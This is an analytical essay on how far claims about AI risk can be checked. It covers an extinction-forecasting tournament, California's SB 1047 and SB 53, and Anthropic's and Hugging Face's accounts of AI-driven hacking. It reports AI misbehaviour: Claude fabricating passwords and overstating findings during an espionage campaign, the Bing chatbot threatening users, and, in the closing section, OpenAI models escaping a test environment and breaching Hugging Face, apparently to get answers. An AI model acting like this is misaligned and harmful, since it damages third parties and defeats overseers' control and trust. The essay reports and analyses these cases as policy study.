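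Survey respondents don't have to defend their answers. To find out what would happen if they did, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, biological risk and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Those who persuaded others were paid for it.

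The median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The gap was widest for extinction caused by AI, where the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Four months of discussion barely changed this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think that would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on a subject where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

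Some participants offered more mundane explanations in the comments on the announcement. They said that feedback could take more than a week to arrive, by which time one of them had forgotten the details, and that written threads were a poor way to discuss the subject. Commenters also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

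The people most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same over the next few years, what happens in that time will do little to settle their dispute.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

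The forecasting results do not show that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction, mainly because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The two groups were also almost equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters came closer on the price of green hydrogen and on carbon capture. Individual participants in either group failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

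The test was weak because it had only thirty-eight questions, many about unlikely events that did not happen, so it could have missed a modest link. The next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. For now, the result is discouraging for anyone who shares Goldman's hope that track records will show which expert to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The group's median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. That is some reason to trust their forecasts of next year's benchmarks, but the tournament gives little reason to extend that trust to their views on extinction.

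### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that if the restriction is based on a probability, somebody has to justify that probability. They know of only three ways to do so.

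An inductive estimate extrapolates from similar past events. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form the reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

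A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event would happen. Asteroid risk is the best example, though the estimate also relies on induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to calculate how often a very large one should occur. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and governance. Some people estimate when AI will match humans by comparing its computing power with the brain's, but that doesn't address whether humans could control it.

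That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think it can have value, because a forecaster who can't explain a hunch may still have a record of good ones. But they use a thought experiment to argue that no record could show that a hunch about extinction is reliable.

A hypothetical forecaster, F, knows and reports the true probability of every event. A second, G, does the same but never reports a probability below a floor ε, such as 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G errs on only a fraction ε of events, which worsens G's average logarithmic score (a standard measure of accuracy) by an amount of the order of ε². Both scores vary much more than that by luck, so the number of forecasts needed to tell F from G grows as 1/ε⁴. For a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred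 million forecasts.

The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both scores alike and most of it cancels, so about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Scoring people on rare events is therefore less hopeless than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But the 1,000 events would have to resemble extinction by AI, and they argue that no reference class of such events exists.

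Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring may also push estimates up, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

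### Whether policy can do without a number

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events can still help policymakers. She says one advantage is accountability, because people who state probabilities about AI's progress leave a record that others can score. The phrase "a serious risk" can't be scored this way, and two officials can agree on it while one means 1% and the other 30%. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her own estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts.

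Legislators who refuse to name a probability of catastrophe still act on one when they vote. Suppose a rule would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that legislators value at $100 trillion. If the chance is p, the rule is worth 0.5 × p × $100 trillion, which equals its cost when p is 0.2%. A legislator who votes against it purely because of the cost is acting as if p were below 0.2%. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

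Whether the experts' disagreement matters depends on the rule's cost. Both tournament medians, 3% and 0.38%, are above the break-even point of 0.2%, so either would justify this rule. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the break-even point would be 2%, and only the 3% median would justify it.

Real votes are harder to interpret. A legislator may doubt that the rule would halve the risk, or may think it wrong to impose such costs for a reason that nobody can demonstrate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a given measure would change the risk, which an extinction probability alone doesn't show. Williams's 70% is more useful here than Irving's 50% because it is explicitly for a world without regulation, but a second figure would be needed for a world with regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if extinction counts as an almost infinite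 loss, multiplying that loss by even a minuscule probability justifies almost anything.

Another reader noticed a weak point in their policy advice. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because restrictions are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. That claim is also a forecast about an event with no reference class. If the uncertainty is as deep as they argue, it is a reason to doubt their forecast as well as their opponents'.

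In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that demanding firm evidence leads governments to neglect risks without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to discount warnings. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would still survive nine flights 39% of the time. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should start with evidence-producing rules, which they can justify without first agreeing on a probability.

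Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median does not measure risk, and a law that makes sense if the probability of extinction is 5% but not if it is 1% should not depend on such a median. They also recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Their critics mostly agree with that recommendation but disagree about how high the range should go.

### Checking the earlier steps: "AI 2027"

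Outsiders can't test an overall probability of extinction, but they can test parts of the reasoning behind it. Suppose someone arrives at 10% by assuming an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by a certain date, a 25% chance that people lose control of it if it does, and a 50% chance of extinction if they lose control. Outsiders can follow progress toward superintelligence, and by that date they will know whether it has arrived. But the total would rise only to 12.5% if superintelligence became certain, and it would still be 5% if the chance of superintelligence fell to 40%. People who disagree about the risk of extinction differ mostly on the other two steps, which are much harder to check in advance.

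The best-known attempt to describe a checkable path to catastrophe is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario includes dated predictions of benchmark scores, company revenues and computing power.

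In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. They had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the actual lead to be two months at most.

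They graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet and combined the results in a way that lowered their score. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Some judgement was unavoidable. For the length of coding task that AI can complete reliably, progress was 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the forecasting model's central path, but 66% when measured against the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track, though they admitted that at least one had been easy.

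At 65% of the pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had contributed to the original project and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. FutureSearch (2026) also notes that the authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the expected date for automated coding slightly earlier again.

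The scenario also predicts that by the end of 2026, the leading company will have $55 billion in yearly revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI software research will progress 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. The revenue and valuation will be easy to look up. Checking the research speed will require data from inside the companies and surveys of staff, who may misjudge how much AI is helping them.

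## California's AI safety bills of 2024 and 2025

California's legislators had to vote on AI safety bills without being able to check forecasts of catastrophe any better than anyone else could. In August 2024 they passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 they passed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report information, and Newsom signed it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

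### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered models made by spending more than $10 million to adapt a covered model. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it included something like a test for uplift.

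Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, the developer had to test the model and record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

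The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August after advice from the industry, and the final version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante.

### What each side said about the bill

Anyone could check some of the claims by reading the bill. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that developers had to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means wilfully stating something known to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

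Other critics said developers would have to guarantee that every possible use of a model was safe. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty. The final version required reasonable care. The claim that the bill would burden small start-ups was also wrong for nearly all of them, although one that spent over $10 million adapting a covered model would have had duties under it.

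The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had a better case when she objected that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. The wording was ambiguous until the last amendments limited the rule to models "controlled by a developer".

Brookings examined only the opponents' claims, and it seems to have read one provision too narrowly itself. It reports that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text limits the largest penalties to roughly those cases, but it also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop any violation.

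Checking some claims required data. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. That was a fair description of the evidence in August 2024, when the small trials by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant uplift. On the other side, Brookings cites a finding that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, which anyone who downloads a model can test.

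No one could check the most important claims. Supporters warned that without rules, future models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Opponents warned that the rules would drive companies out of California. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that talk of an exodus was "complete nonsense", but they spoke anonymously and had no more evidence than the people who predicted one. The magazine made a stronger point, that the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, so companies could not have avoided it by moving their head offices. Because the bill was vetoed, no one could find out whether companies would have left. No large AI company is known to have left because of SB 53, but that law demands much less than the vetoed bill would have.

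### Polls on the same bill

Between 9 August and 13 September 2024, pollsters found support for SB 1047 as low as 28% and as high as 78%.

The low figure comes from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted while opposing the bill. Respondents first read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years. The state had about 18 million jobs in total. Respondents then read that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay fines of tens of millions of dollars.

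A fine of that size was possible. The bill's final text set the penalty for a violation that caused harm at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. But a company that has spent that much on one model isn't a small start-up. Wiener called the question the most manipulative he had ever seen. The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill.

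The high figure comes from Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a YouGov poll for a group whose Californian affiliate co-sponsored the bill. The poll listed catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent and included no argument against it. It also sampled voters nationwide, while the other polls covered only Californians.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, gave arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After critics complained about the survey's wording, AIPI wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. USC's *State poll* (2024) reports that three universities also asked about the bill.

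| Poll (2024) | Excerpt from the description of the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | "fear mongering", "red tape"; "dangerous purposes" | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | "orders from state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | "must add reasonable safeguards" | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | "centralization of power"; "cyberattacks" | 62% | 25% |
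| USC, 12–25 September | "adopt safety measures" | 57% | 15% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a 50-point gap. Wording probably explains most of it, though no pollster tested this by giving different wordings to random halves of one sample. Many respondents also had no firm view. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% thought their representatives should vote for it, and 38% were unsure.

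The poll that Ball helped write deserves the most weight, because an opponent had agreed that the question was fair. Judging by that poll and the universities' poll, most Californian voters probably favoured the bill once somebody had described it to them. Newsom could not learn from either poll whether the bill would prevent a catastrophe.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and explained why in a three-page letter to the Senate (Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it too strict about harmless uses, because it applied the same standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in risky settings.

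Newsom stood between the two camps on evidence. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he would not accept "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he wanted any Californian rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

Newsom did not explain what such an analysis would contain or what result would have persuaded him to sign, so his standard of evidence was as hard to test as many of the warnings. His forecast that small models might become as dangerous as large ones was plausible, but he offered no evidence for it, and the bill's supporters had plausible forecasts too.

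Senator Scott Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis, arguing that some of "the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. That is a reason to trust the people who wrote the bill, in Hardwig's sense, but it adds no evidence about the models. Other leading researchers, including Li, opposed the bill.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Newsom faced the evidence dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) attribute this dilemma to how fast AI changes. They add that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work.

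In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm, measure how much risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, list the possible policies, and work out in advance which would suit which circumstances.

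Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that demanding a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who might otherwise investigate.

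Casper and colleagues point out that industries have called for more evidence in the past to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues also found that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors, including Li, had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose.

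Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what a company may make, as a ban on a food ingredient does. A process rule limits how the company makes it or requires the company to provide information, as a nutrition labeling requirement does. They think ignorance about AI is a reason to pass process rules immediately, and list fifteen aims for such rules.

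Suppose legislators think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. If it is, going without safeguards costs society an average of $5 billion a year. Compulsory safeguards would prevent all of that loss and cost $1 billion a year. On present evidence, they are not worth requiring, because their expected savings are 0.1 × $5 billion, or $500 million a year, which is half their cost.

Now suppose that a reporting rule costs $50 million and would reveal within a year whether the danger is real. One time in ten, legislators would discover that they needed the safeguards, and would gain $4 billion the next year by requiring them. The average gain that year would be $400 million, eight times the cost of the rule. But if the reports had only a one in ten chance of revealing a real danger, the average gain would be $40 million, less than the rule costs. And if the first sign of danger were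 an irreversible catastrophe, the reports might come too late.

The argument for process rules is therefore strong if companies' reports would be informative, but much weaker if companies could leave out important information. It also supports only part of SB 1047, because the audits, test records and incident reports were process rules, while the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a substantive rule. Newsom could have accepted all of Casper and colleagues' reasoning and still objected to that ban.

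The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it seems. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas in 2024 there was no comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real, but estimating how often a demand for evidence is a mistake would require including feared harms that never occurred. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, mostly agrees with them but notes another difference, which is that some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their own products.

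Bommasani and colleagues are right that governments should be more careful about rules that are costly or hard to reverse. But they don't specify how high the standard should be or who would have to produce the evidence. Measuring the risk that AI adds, for example, may require models that only the companies can provide. Casper and colleagues object, with some justification, that nobody could tell when the proposed research was finished.

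The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policies, and they also want incident reporting and monitoring. The two groups differ mainly over whether the law should compel companies to provide the information now.

### From the expert report to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify". It drew on historical analysis and simulations as well as empirical research, so it did not require evidence that harm had already happened.

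On 9 July Wiener expanded SB 53 to include many of the experts' recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California Assembly analysis shows that one version required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The evidence of catastrophic danger had not become firm in that year, and SB 53's own findings refer to capabilities that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". The bigger change was that the state asked less of companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law a pared-down successor to SB 1047, noting, for example, that it has no shutdown rule. SB 53 keeps the feature that Newsom had criticised first, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its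 duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, contains the law's full text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

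A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. But the law sets no minimum standard for these, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much third-party evaluators were involved.

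Under SB 53, companies may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This helps outsiders tell whether a company is withholding dangerous information or commercial secrets. SB 53 only requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol on request.

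Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. There are four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
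- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The reports are confidential. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

The law forbids developers to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem in other work must rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as some contractors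 and unpaid advisers.

The provision most relevant to unverifiable claims bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban covers both warnings and reassurances, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The ban can do little about forecasts, so it mostly affects claims about tests and safeguards. Even for those claims, the Attorney General would need evidence of what the company knew, and would probably depend on a whistleblower to learn that there was anything to investigate. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI's average hourly revenue in 2025.

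A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the ban would discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all, because silence is safest. The good-faith exemption should reduce this temptation, and large developers have to publish their risk assessments anyway. Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview, three months after the law took effect, suggest that the ban did not silence everyone. It may still have made some companies more guarded, which would be hard to detect.

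### The law's first year

The first public accusation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against behaviour like deception and sabotage for models with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

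OpenAI answered that its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 had turned the framework from a promise into a legal duty, and because the framework was public, outsiders could judge the dispute over its wording. They couldn't judge the claim about independence this way, because OpenAI had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion.

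The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December there appeared to have been no public enforcement action under the law.

The hack that OpenAI disclosed in the summer hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's government said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That fits the statute, which covers a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The law also did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards.

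SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", even if no one was injured. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

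This is a serious failure for a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. The public heard about the hacks because the companies chose to disclose them. The failure also means that few or no incidents in the state's first yearly summary would be poor evidence that little went wrong.

Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still regard SB 53 as a critical first step and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They want California to make sure the government hears about serious incidents and to strengthen outside evaluation. Their report discloses that several people who worked on it have since joined AI companies or the state agency that receives the incident reports. In December, California's lawmakers introduced bills that include independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten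 Rules* (2026), although a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI development for three years.

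## Two reports of hacking by AI systems: one company's account and one confirmed by the victim

How much outsiders can confirm about a past attack depends on who holds the records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its model Claude to break into other organisations, and nearly all the public evidence came from Anthropic. In July 2026 Hugging Face reported that an AI system had broken into its computers, and five days later OpenAI said the system was its own.

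### Anthropic's account of a spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying those affected.

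Anthropic claimed that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It believed this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. It also reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

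Anthropic said it estimated the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, but it did not publish the calculation. The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share was at least 86%, but the operator used those minutes to decide whether to go ahead with the attack.

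The percentage also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. Suppose they spent 500 hours building it, and the attacks then took 100 hours, of which Claude did 85. Claude would have done 85% of the attacking but only 14% of the whole project. Klein also estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. That estimate is more informative than the percentage because it compares the attack with what people could have done on their own, though it still comes from Anthropic.

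A shorter summary that Anthropic published under the same title first said the attack made "thousands of requests per second". The next day the company openly corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a far lower rate. Only Anthropic had the logs needed to tell which figure was right. Journalists also made mistakes. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had said that they tried to.

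Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the operation. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The office hours are weak evidence, since people in several other countries share China's time zone. The overlap with known groups would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. Klein said there was other evidence he could not reveal.

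Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, because they were likely to be caught. She suggested they may have wanted to be seen. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Outsiders had no way to tell which account was right.

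### The missing technical traces

Security researchers complained most about the absence of indicators of compromise, the technical traces an attack leaves behind. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these include the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from. Investigators usually publish them so that other organisations can search their own records for matches. An organisation that finds a match can infer that the same group attacked it, and its records then confirm the campaign independently of whoever first reported it.

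Anthropic published no such traces and named no victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that defenders could do nothing with the report. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Some recipients may well have confirmed parts of the story, but none has done so publicly. Klein gave no reason for withholding the indicators from the public. Publishing them can warn attackers to change their tools, but these attackers had already lost their accounts, and governments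 publish details of Chinese spying campaigns despite that risk.

Indicators of compromise would have proved less than the critics implied. They could have shown that the attacks happened and perhaps helped identify the attackers, but a victim's records can't show whether a person or Claude chose each command. The evidence for the 80–90% figure is in Anthropic's logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but listed what defenders still didn't know, including how often people had stepped in and which tasks AI had sped up. To answer her, Anthropic would have had to publish prompts and failures as well as the indicators.

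Some sceptics went further and doubted that AI agents could carry out attacks with many steps unless people guided them. Eight months later, OpenAI's models carried out such an attack without that guidance. The later breach makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it is not evidence about what happened in September 2025.

### Murphy, LeCun and the House committee

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, warned about unregulated AI on the day Anthropic published its report, according to Common Dreams. He took the attack as proof that regulation was urgent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being played. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears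 for regulatory capture*.

Neither Murphy nor LeCun is known to have had evidence about the attack beyond what Anthropic had made public. Murphy's conclusion depended on the company's account being right, and he reached it before the company corrected its claim about the attack's speed. LeCun's claim about Anthropic's motives was no easier to check, and Meta, which had released open models, stood to lose from the rules he was warning about. Even if LeCun was right about the motives, the attack could have happened as Anthropic described.

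On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing on 17 December. Its letter repeats the 30 targets, the 80–90% figure and the attribution to China. It also mentions Claude's fabrications, which many summaries left out. The footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal story from the same day, but the committee wrote that the incident "demonstrates" what state hackers can now do with American AI.

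The committee asked no questions in its letter and treated the facts that most needed checking as established. It could have asked how Anthropic calculated the percentage, how many intrusions had succeeded, or which government agency had seen the indicators. Members could still ask these questions at the hearing.

### The breach that the victim reported first

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" and says the company did not know which model was behind it. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20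 July, still did not name a culprit.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) reported that during a test of their hacking abilities, several of its models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers.

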